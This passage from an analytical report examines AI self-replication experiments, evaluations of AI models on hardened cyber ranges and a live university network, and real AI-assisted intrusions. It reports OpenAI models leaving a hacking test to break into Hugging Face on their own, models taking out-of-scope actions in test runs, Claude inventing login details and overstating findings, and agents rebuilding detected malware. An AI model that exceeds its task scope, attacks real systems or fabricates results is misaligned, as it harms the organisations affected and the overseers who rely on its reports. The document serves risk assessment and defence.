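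The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), a record of the controversy with links to the original statements, gives two conditions that are essential for interpreting this result. Every imitation device had an open port that required no login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The program installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on each device. As with Claude in Palisade's test, the model that did the difficult work was not copied.

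Five trials also say little about how often the program would succeed if someone repeated the experiment many times. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Suppose that p is the true chance of reaching all eight machines in a trial. The chance of doing so at least four times out of five is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

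This comes to 2.5% when p is about 28%, so at any lower rate the researchers would have been very lucky to see four successes. For the upper limit, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − p⁵, which falls to 2.5% when p is a little over 99%. The true rate could therefore lie between roughly 28% and 99%. Sixteen successes in 20 trials, which is also 80%, would have narrowed the range to 56–94%.

The count of machines, 39 out of 40, makes the result look firmer than it is, because machines within a trial are not independent tests. They had the same open port and the same software, so a program that had worked out how to install a model on one would very likely manage it on the next. The total also includes the machine on which the researchers planted the program in each trial.

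The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2 can do this under these conditions, since four complete successes are unlikely to happen by accident. It is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, so anyone who uses 80% in a risk model should also try 30%.

### What "months away" assumes

Zhou and Freeman's forecast is about models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. In their tests, these models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman argue that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small self-copying systems may be possible "soon after". The Dispute Index notes that the researchers call the date a rough estimate.

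The assumed rate of improvement is plausible. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen did better than an older model more than four times its size, and Anthropic's models went from 5% to 81% on the same task. But the forecast depends on more than improving ability. GLM-5.2 worked from a server, while an equally skilled small model would have to do the same work from the captured devices, at roughly the speed of the TV boxes, and keep track of its progress through a job that lasts days. The experiments tested skill and slow hardware separately.

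The worm would also have to be able to break into the devices. Kimwolf shows that somebody took over millions of cheap devices, so their weak security is also a problem outside the laboratory. It does not show how many devices have the open port that the test relied on.

Palisade's results make the forecast look late in one respect. In May its 27-billion-parameter model, small by Zhou and Freeman's definition, had already completed the whole cycle, including the break-in, in a third of attempts. The two findings are compatible because Palisade's targets were servers with GPUs, where setting up a model is fairly routine. Zhou and Freeman's forecast that self-copying small models are months away therefore applies only to household gadgets.

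One such gadget may be able to run only a weak model. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, as much as one of the TV boxes. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's trial of one very small model, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests why Zhou and Freeman needed 15 boxes to run a model worth testing.

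### The dispute over Anthropic's post

Gregory Kurtzer objected to more than the missing passwords. According to The Dispute Index, he argued on X that nothing in the experiments amounted to hacking, agency or self-replication. Nolan reports that he also said the researchers' own testing software had launched the programs, the researchers had told the programs to spread, and the experiment was "engineered to succeed" but still failed to demonstrate its headline claim.

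On hacking, he is right about the Android test, and Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the open port themselves. They described the result as an upper bound on real-world success, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the tests left out some security steps. Adding a login could only lower GLM-5.2's success rate on these devices, but the result does not limit what a later model could do.

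According to 量子位, the port was left open because other tests had already shown models finding targets and exploiting flaws, whereas setting up a model on an unfamiliar device was still unsolved. That is a sensible way to study the setup step, but someone still has to combine the steps, and small models failed at that.

Kurtzer's denial of self-replication depends on what counts as the "self". GLM-5.2 never left its server, so it did not copy itself. The program did install working copies of a smaller model across the network, but those copies could not direct the next round. Zhou and Freeman conceded the main point in their paper, as quoted by Saxton: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

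The objection about agency is weaker. The researchers started the program and told it to spread, as the owner of any worm would. They did not tell it how to get a model running on each device, and working that out was the ability they wanted to measure. If Kurtzer meant that the program did not spread on its own initiative, he is right, but the post's main claim was about what models can do.

The Dispute Index records that Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections. In its headline, The Register accused Anthropic of stoking fears by conjuring up a threat that does not exist yet. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

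There is little disagreement about what happened in the laboratory, and Zhou and Freeman themselves stated nearly every technical weakness the critics named. The dispute is over whether the results justify a public warning with a date attached. "Doesn't exist yet" fairly describes the threat, but it doesn't rebut a forecast, which is about something that hasn't happened. The critics have a better case when they complain about emphasis, because the post opens with smart ovens and a deadline and only later explains that the devices were unlocked and the directing model ran elsewhere.

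The experiments that copied a model, or tested the parts of doing so, compare as follows.

| Experiment | What was copied | Who chose the targets | Defences present | Trials and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | The model's own parameters | Researchers, on their own system | None to get past | 10 per model; 50% and 90% succeeded |
| Fudan, March 2025 | The model's own parameters | Researchers, on their own system | None to get past | Hundreds in all; 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
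| RepliBench, 2025 | Varied by task | Test designers | Simple security in some tasks | 86 tasks, scored over ten attempts; no credible threat found |
| Palisade, May 2026 | Qwen parameters, with the harness and instructions | Researchers; the agent found the flaw | Flawed web applications; no intrusion prevention | 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, 33% for GPT-5.4, 6% to 33% for Qwen |
| Zhou and Freeman, nine hardware types | Llama 3.1 8B, installed by Qwen3.5-9B | Researchers | Set-up task only, no break-in | Worked on 8 of 9 types |
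| Zhou and Freeman, TV boxes | Nothing spread; researchers divided up Gemma 4 by hand | Researchers, using their own boxes | No attack took place | One group of 15 boxes; 0.39 tokens per second |
| Zhou and Freeman, imitation Android devices | A model with 8 billion parameters, directed by GLM-5.2 from a server | Researchers built the network; the program found the machines | Open port with no login | 5 trials; 4 reached all 8 machines |

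## Do the results hold against hardened or live networks?

The self-replication experiments used easy targets, so they don't show how well the AI would do against better security. Other researchers have tested AI attackers on a simulated network with strong security, on a working university network, and on the same tasks with defences switched on and off. None of those attackers copied itself, but the tests roughly measure the ability to break into a network and move through it, which a worm also needs. AI can now do both on a well-secured simulated network if nobody responds to the attack, but there is much less evidence about how it performs when defenders respond.

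### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI, the UK institute behind RepliBench, also built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company with weak security. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

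AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no defensive software, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alerts.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The new version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress. No model had finished Cooling Tower before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first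 AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network encrypts or signs its internal traffic, runs protective software on its computers, and has a separate workstation for administrators. Nobody planted a way in. A model started with a network connection but no login, and had to obtain the secret that gives administrator control over the research department's Windows machines.

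AISI announced on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range was not trivial.

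Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin's (2026) headline about the same test, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a time that cannot be typical, because half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took at least three times as long.

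### What Zero Energy settles

Critics of earlier demonstrations often complained that the researchers had planted the flaws, which guarantees that a way in exists and usually that somebody already knows how to use it. On Zero Energy, the models had to find their own way in. AISI describes them forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing tools as they went, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The complaint still applies to the Toronto worm and to Palisade's experiment, but it is no longer a general reason to doubt that AI can break into a network whose builders tried to secure it.

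The result also counters the argument that such attacks would cost too much. At the rate of about $60 an hour that researchers have used for professional testers in the US, $168 buys less than three hours of work. That price covers only running the model, though, and an outside attacker could not simply pay it and get the same service, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's test therefore shows what an attacker could do with an unprotected model of this quality, but not how often someone could get that much help from the public version.

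A mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, so the 23 successful runs still count as successes against the network AISI built. But nobody knows how many of them would have succeeded if the router had been configured as designed.

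Zorz reports that AISI also listed other ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in a simulation. One of these shields login secrets, and the models' goal was to obtain a login secret. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The protective software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.

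Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but this range applies only to further runs on the same network. Zero Energy was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations depend on cloud services. A real company could be harder to attack, because cloud providers add their own monitoring, or easier, because employees reuse passwords and old systems accumulate. Even human attackers get very different results from one organisation to the next. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA described two simulated attacks by its own staff that ended very differently because of the security hurdles they met (Geller 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*).

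A worm also could not carry the two Astra models with it, because they run on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could cut off a worm that sent them requests. Zero Energy is strong evidence about what an attacker with a leading model could do, but only indirect evidence about self-sustaining worms, which depend on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

### A live university network

A simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, instead used the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. They built a harness called ARTEMIS and tested two versions, one using GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models. Ten security professionals searched the same network for flaws. Everyone had the same type of starting machine and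 a student-level account, and the researchers compared ten hours of work from each.

The scoring gave points for how serious a flaw was and how much skill it took to find and use. The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, with 95.2 points against 111.4 for the best professional. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. Counting only valid findings would have put it third, so its high rank does not depend much on the scoring formula. The GPT-5 version came seventh, ahead of five of the ten professionals, but only six of its 11 findings were valid. Eight of the professionals submitted no false findings.

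The abstract compares "certain ARTEMIS variants" at $18 an hour with professionals at $60. The $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a person. The study therefore supports the claim that one AI system was as good as most of these professionals, and the claim that a different one was much cheaper. Both used 2025 models, which are now well behind the best. One run of each version against ten people is also too small a sample to say much about the exact ranking.

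The university network also gives a rough idea of how common flaws are outside a laboratory. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws on about 8,000 machines, or one for every 163 machines. The true number is certainly higher, since they had little time and most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people. A single flaw may also affect several machines. Even so, flaws were much less common than on the Toronto network, where every machine had one. If a worm as capable as the one in Toronto spent equal effort on every machine, and only one in 163 had a usable flaw, it would need about 500 attempts to produce each new copy instead of three. A competent attacker would look for promising targets first, so it would need fewer than 500.

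ARTEMIS had to find and demonstrate flaws, which is a smaller job than taking over a network. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get further in, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported what it had found and moved on, sometimes missing a more serious problem on the same machine.

The university required firewalls and prompt repairs, with intrusion detection and monitoring on its more sensitive machines. But the IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. This kept the comparison between people and AI fair, but the study cannot show how far either would have got as real intruders. AI agents have also broken out of tests and reached real systems by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this happening during its own testing in July 2026, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that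 agents have mostly done it by basic means.

The three tests differ as follows on the conditions that matter most.

| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Planted route of 32 steps | No planted route; updates from before September 2026 | Ordinary flaws in a working network |
| Starting access | Access to the network | Connection but no login, plus extra reach from a router error | Student-level account |
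| Automated defences | None | Protective software on computers, with some Windows protections off | Firewalls; detection software on more sensitive machines |
| People responding | None | None | IT staff watched but let flagged actions through |
| Cost of being noticed | None | None, beyond what the software blocked | None |

### Defences, and the cost of getting caught

Researchers have to run the same attack with and without a defence to measure its effect. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a later stage of an attack, when an AI agent already has limited access to a machine and must keep a foothold there after the owner cancels the original login or restarts the system. The researchers ran 128 tasks with the computers' own security controls off and then on, and gave each agent three tries at every task.

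| Agent's model | Tasks solved, controls off | Tasks solved, controls on | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 (40.6%) | 17 (13.3%) | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 52 (40.6%) | 14 (10.9%) | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 (34.4%) | 13 (10.2%) | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 (33.6%) | 11 (8.6%) | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 (18.8%) | 7 (5.5%) | 71% |

Chen and colleagues report the drop in percentage points, which makes it look much bigger for some models than for others. But each model lost nearly the same share of its successes, about seven in ten. The models that were better at the undefended tasks were hardly any better at coping with the defences. When a control blocked a command, the agents often mistook this for an ordinary error and retried with small changes, which anybody watching would easily notice.

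The same seven-in-ten reduction may not apply to newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol did best here but failed every run on Zero Energy. The Astra models solved it, so they may well lose less to controls like these. Unlike a person, the controls also cannot investigate an alarm or disconnect a machine. *ZERO-APT* (2026) simulated attacks against an automated defender and found that their success rate fell from 94% to 77% to 52% as the researchers made the defender stronger.

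Both experiments suggest that defences reduce success a great deal without ending it, and for some attackers a lower success rate might be good enough. If a failed attack costs only the price of running the model, an attacker can afford many failures. Suppose that an attempt costs c to run and succeeds with probability p, that defenders catch it with probability q, and that getting caught costs the attacker a further L. The average cost of one success is then

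(c + qL) / p

On Zero Energy nobody could catch the model and it always succeeded, so each success cost about $168. If a security team caught nine attempts in ten and the tenth succeeded, the running cost of a success would be $1,680, which is still cheap. If the attacker also lost $5,000 in accounts and equipment each time it was caught, a success would cost about $46,700, nearly all of it due to being caught. The 90% and the $5,000 are invented, but they illustrate why a low running cost is a poor measure of how attractive an attack on a defended company would be.

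The size of L depends on who is attacking. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can move on to the next one. A spy who wants one particular company's research may get only one chance, because after an alarm the company can close the route and search for others. None of the three network tests penalized the AI for setting off an alarm, so they also don't show whether a model would attack more cautiously, and more slowly, if it were penalized.

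The time an attack takes also matters, because *Zero Energy* runs that took 15 or 42 hours would have given a security team most of a day or longer to notice something. A defence that only delays an attack can still be worth having if somebody uses the extra time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which places AI defenders on simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines, therefore records how long an attacker takes to reach its first target, as well as how many targets it reaches and what the defender costs to run.

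### Why tests err in both directions

A test can make a model look more capable than it is if the model has seen the answers. Published explanations of flaws that have been public for years end up in training data. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Familiarity probably explains part of that gap. The newer flaws may also be harder, since the testers rebuilt the benchmark because the old one no longer distinguished between good models.

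Tests of single skills also overstate how well models would do in a real attack, which requires them to connect the steps and recover when one goes wrong. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which involves one weakness, but finished the 32-step attack in only 30% of attempts.

A pass-or-fail range hides partial ability, which makes progress look more sudden than it is. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding on every attempt in one generation. Irregular tested the same two generations on 226 separate challenges using real systems, and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a large improvement, but the older model could already solve some of the challenges and the newer one still failed most of them.

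Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is, for example by stopping too soon. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines how results change with the token budget, using data from the same range scored by nine milestones. Older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest keep improving past a million tokens, so a small budget would hide much of the difference between them. A bigger budget does not explain the result on Zero Energy, however, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there used 73 million tokens, fewer than Mythos Preview was allowed on the much easier range.

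A poor harness can hide even more of a model's ability. In the university study, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with OpenAI's Codex and 19.4, which was last place, with a harness called CyAgent. On a standard set of hacking puzzles, the same model did about equally well with ARTEMIS and CyAgent, at 48.6% and 45.9%. Comparing the harnesses only on puzzles would have suggested that the choice hardly mattered. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar result. Only Claude Mythos finished the consultancy's test of breaking into a live network, until a cheap harness let other models catch up.

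Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It then found each of them at least once. ARTEMIS had the technical skill but had not noticed where to use it, so a person steering it might have achieved much more with the same system. Two other AI systems in the study found nothing because their models refused the task, which looks the same in a table of results as a lack of ability.

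The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in practice. For cyberattacks, test results can be wrong in both directions, and the errors do not cancel out. A weak harness or a small budget makes a score a lower limit on what the model can do. An undefended network makes the same score an upper limit on how often the attack would work against a company that defends itself. Mythos Preview's three successes out of ten on The Last Ones probably understate the model's ability on that network and probably overstate how often it would succeed on a well-defended one.

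## What AI-enabled attacks have been observed outside the laboratory?

Spies, criminals and at least one political activist have used AI agents to attack real organisations, and in some of those attacks the AI did most of the technical work. Most of the detail about these attacks comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. Outsiders can often confirm that an attack took place but can rarely check how much of it the AI did. As of 5 December 2026, no public report has confirmed a worm that uses an AI model to break into real computers and spread from one to the next.

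### The closest find to an AI worm

In mid-October, *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) and *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) still described AI worms as a future threat. Both articles were reporting Zhou and Freeman's forecast, so they are weak evidence that no such worm existed. Mousicos even credits Anthropic with identifying the threat first, although the Toronto paper had appeared four months earlier.

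The security company Symantec set up a decoy server that imitated an unprotected AI service, to see who would try to misuse it. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the decoy captured the full instructions of an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without asking a person. The agent had about 74 tools, and its tasks included scanning for targets, breaking in, stealing passwords, installing cryptocurrency-mining software, and reinfecting machines it had already compromised. It ran on AI services that strangers had left open to the internet, so its operators did not have to pay for a model.

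Unlike the Toronto worm, which was designed to install its own model, this agent used models that were already running, so their owners could cut it off by closing the exposed services. The decoy did not execute the agent's tools, so the researchers learned what the operators intended but did not see the agent succeed or fail. The find supports a narrow use claim, that somebody had built such an agent and was trying to run it. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but that total covers everyone who contacted it and does not measure the size of this operation.

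Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes malware linked to a verse with a misleading name, PoeLLM. Four words in the verse point infected machines to new servers, but a program can look up four words without a large language model (LLM). To call this an AI worm, investigators would have to show that a model was choosing the targets or working out how to break in.

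### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. Anthropic said AI carried out 80–90% of the "tactical operations" independently, The Blaze reported. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later study by three Anthropic researchers (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), explains that the attackers had connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools and that Claude ran the commands itself. People chose the targets and, Anthropic said, stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. ThreatDown, a security vendor, writes that investigations confirmed several successful intrusions.

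The 80–90% figure depends on what counts as an operation. A conventional scanning program can make thousands of connections after a person types one command, so software has performed most of the actions in many attacks for decades. If a person spent an hour deciding which stolen account to use and Claude then ran 500 commands, nearly all the counted actions would be Claude's. The figure does show that the attackers let the AI run long stretches of the attack without supervision. A scanner cannot run an attack this way because it does not choose the next step.

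Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, the addresses, files and other traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. Without them, nobody else could confirm the campaign or find out whether they had been a victim. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such good results from models that often frustrate everyone else. Anthropic had reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which is hard to reconcile with a very small human role.

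These objections weaken the percentage more than the claim that the campaign happened. Anthropic banned the accounts and said it had notified the victims, so a wholly invented campaign would have been easy to expose. The disclosure supports a use claim but does not give the size of any harm. It is also some evidence for usability, because a few of the intrusions into real organisations succeeded with people directing them.

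Guru and colleagues later gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used only 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers with medium scores. They attribute the difference to the harness, which let Claude link the stages of an attack. The Toronto team reached a similar conclusion about its own system. However, the score is Anthropic's own and is partly based on how much the model contributed, so it isn't independent evidence for the 80–90% figure.

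### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives much more detail and includes the technical indicators that critics had complained were missing the year before. Its longest case is a Russian-aligned espionage operation. Public reporting links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation used AI workflows to research targets, set up and send deceptive emails, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the actor's malware, AI agents rebuilt it. The person running the operation stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.

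CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reported that the campaign "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations. Anthropic counted the organisations that appeared in the group's planning, reconnaissance or live operations, so some may only have been listed as possible targets. The group still stole email from at least eight organisations, the full software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

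Microsoft had already published a report in July on the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi, so a second company had independently seen part of the operation. But only Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, so its account is the only evidence of how much of the work the AI did.

The other cases involve less experienced or less well-funded attackers. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens (digital passes that keep a user logged in) from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all of the work. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used AI to search for new security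 flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some of these may not be real, since a model that invents login details can also invent flaws, but the group confirmed several in its own laboratory.

A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt to reach it failed.

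Anthropic argues that a year earlier these campaigns would have needed many skilled people. That is plausible for the activist, who apparently worked alone. It is less clear for ShinyHunters, which was already known for large data thefts and might have stolen much of the same data without AI, though more slowly. The company also reports that in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step, so the amount of work the AI did is a poor guide to the damage. These cases are strong evidence that attackers used AI and that real victims were harmed, but they do not establish how much of the harm was due to AI.

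None of the attacks used Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. They relied mostly on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails and attacks on unpatched equipment, so the attackers evidently did not need the abilities that the hardest laboratory tests measure.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Guru and colleagues give a broader picture than individual cases, which cannot show what attackers usually do with AI. They used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to classify the requests from each of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

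Most of the accounts used Claude for preparation. About two-thirds (560) used it to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. A worm has to do this without help, so the use most relevant to the laboratory demonstrations was among the rarest. The figure may be low because attackers did not need AI for this step, because Claude refused or was bad at it, or because Anthropic banned accounts before they got that far.

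The best-known result is that the share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. An account can therefore score highly for writing malware that nobody used, so higher scores don't show that damage increased. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, but users made fewer requests to build malware and more for tasks that make sense only once an attacker is inside a network.

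Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may overrepresent elaborate operations, which leave more detail than clumsy ones. The study also cannot support their broader claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, since the number of bans depends partly on how hard Anthropic looks. It is good evidence that hundreds of people misused one company's models in these ways.

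### Google's reports on malware and a new flaw

Google's threat-intelligence team has documented attacks in which the AI's role is visible in the malware itself. In November 2025 it described PromptSteal, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. People got the program onto a victim's computer and decided what it should look for. The program then queried an open-weight Qwen model over the internet for commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Ukraine's national cyber-response team had described the same program in July under the name LameHug.

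The outside evidence for PromptSteal is better than for Anthropic's cases, because the program contains its requests to the model, and anyone with a copy can read them. The requests also suggest that the AI added little, since the commands were simple enough for a programmer to have written in advance. PromptSteal therefore supports a use claim but hardly any claim about marginal risk. The same report covered PromptFlux, a program that asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code. Google judged PromptFlux to be experimental and not yet able to compromise a victim's computer.

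Google reported a more serious case in May 2026. It had found criminals with a working exploit for a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw that the software's maker has had no days to fix. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a widely used administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit, and thought its own intervention might have prevented the attack.

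The maker of the tool could confirm that the flaw was real. The evidence for AI use came from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an apparently invented severity score. Those are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked an AI to write the code. The case supports the claim that criminals use AI to write exploits for new flaws, but it is not evidence of harm if Google did stop them in time.

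### PromptLock, the ransomware that came from a university

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET said it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write the scripts that searched for files and encrypted them. ESET found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The company said PromptLock looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that it had not seen the program used in an attack. Many headlines left out these caveats, and PromptLock became widely known as ransomware found in the field.

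Soon afterwards a team at New York University recognised the program as its own. The researchers had built it as a prototype for a study and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing without identifying it as academic work.

ESET was right about what PromptLock could do, but the claim that it was in use was wrong because there were no attackers or victims. Criminals, defenders and researchers all upload files to VirusTotal, so finding malware there shows only that somebody had a copy. An analyst also could not have told from the way PromptLock worked whether a criminal or a graduate student had written it. PromptSteal also came to light as code that called a model, but Ukrainian investigators could connect it to attacks on government bodies.

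### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, announced that an intruder had gained access to part of the live systems that run its service. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". It reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models.

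Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, Fortune (2026) reported, and people generally assumed the incident was an attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking challenge, and the models left the test environment because they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

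The incident is some of the best available evidence about usability, because Hugging Face was defending itself and had not planted any flaws or arranged its network for a test. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. Either the unreleased model made the difference, or this live company was easier to get into than the simulation, or both. Because the second explanation is possible, a failure on a hard range does not show that a model is harmless to ordinary companies.

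However, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded to it, whereas AISI's ranges had no defenders to do so. The company did much of its analysis with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had directed Anthropic's Android experiment, because the safeguards on US models hindered its investigators. The incident is also a single case that became public because the attack succeeded. We cannot estimate a success rate from it without knowing how many other companies would have kept the same agents out.

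Nobody chose Hugging Face as a victim or tried to profit from the intrusion, so it was not a criminal campaign. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, much as AISI later did for Zero Energy. The incident is therefore not evidence that attackers are using autonomous agents. It does bear on whether a model would attack something without being told to, which Palisade's experiment left open. These models had a hacking task, but they extended it to a real company on their own. Axios reports that AISI found GPT-5.6 Sol attempted some out-of-scope or forbidden action in 12.6% of its cybersecurity test runs, though most such actions are presumably much less drastic.

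The field cases differ in what the AI did and in how much of it outsiders could confirm.

| Case | What the AI did | What people did | What outsiders could check | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Ran most of the individual steps | Chose targets and approved key decisions | Very little; no indicators published | Use; some usability |
| Russian-aligned operation, 2026 | Built tools, sent emails, ran commands, sorted data | Set direction and refined the workflows | Published indicators; Microsoft saw part of it | Use; harm, but not the AI's share |
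| 832 banned accounts | Mostly helped to write malware | Carried out most later stages, if any | Summary figures only | Use, mainly for preparation |
| PromptSteal, 2025 | Wrote simple commands | Delivered the malware and set its task | The requests, in the malware itself | Use |
| Zero-day exploit, 2026 | Probably wrote the exploit and helped to find the flaw | Planned the attack | The flaw; AI's role inferred from style | Use in preparing an attack |
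| Symantec's captured agent, 2026 | Planned and drove the attack, by design | Built the agent and set goals | Its instructions, but no results | Attempted use |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Carried out the intrusion | Ran a test with reduced safeguards | Matching accounts from victim and developer | Usability, in one instance |

### What investigators cannot see

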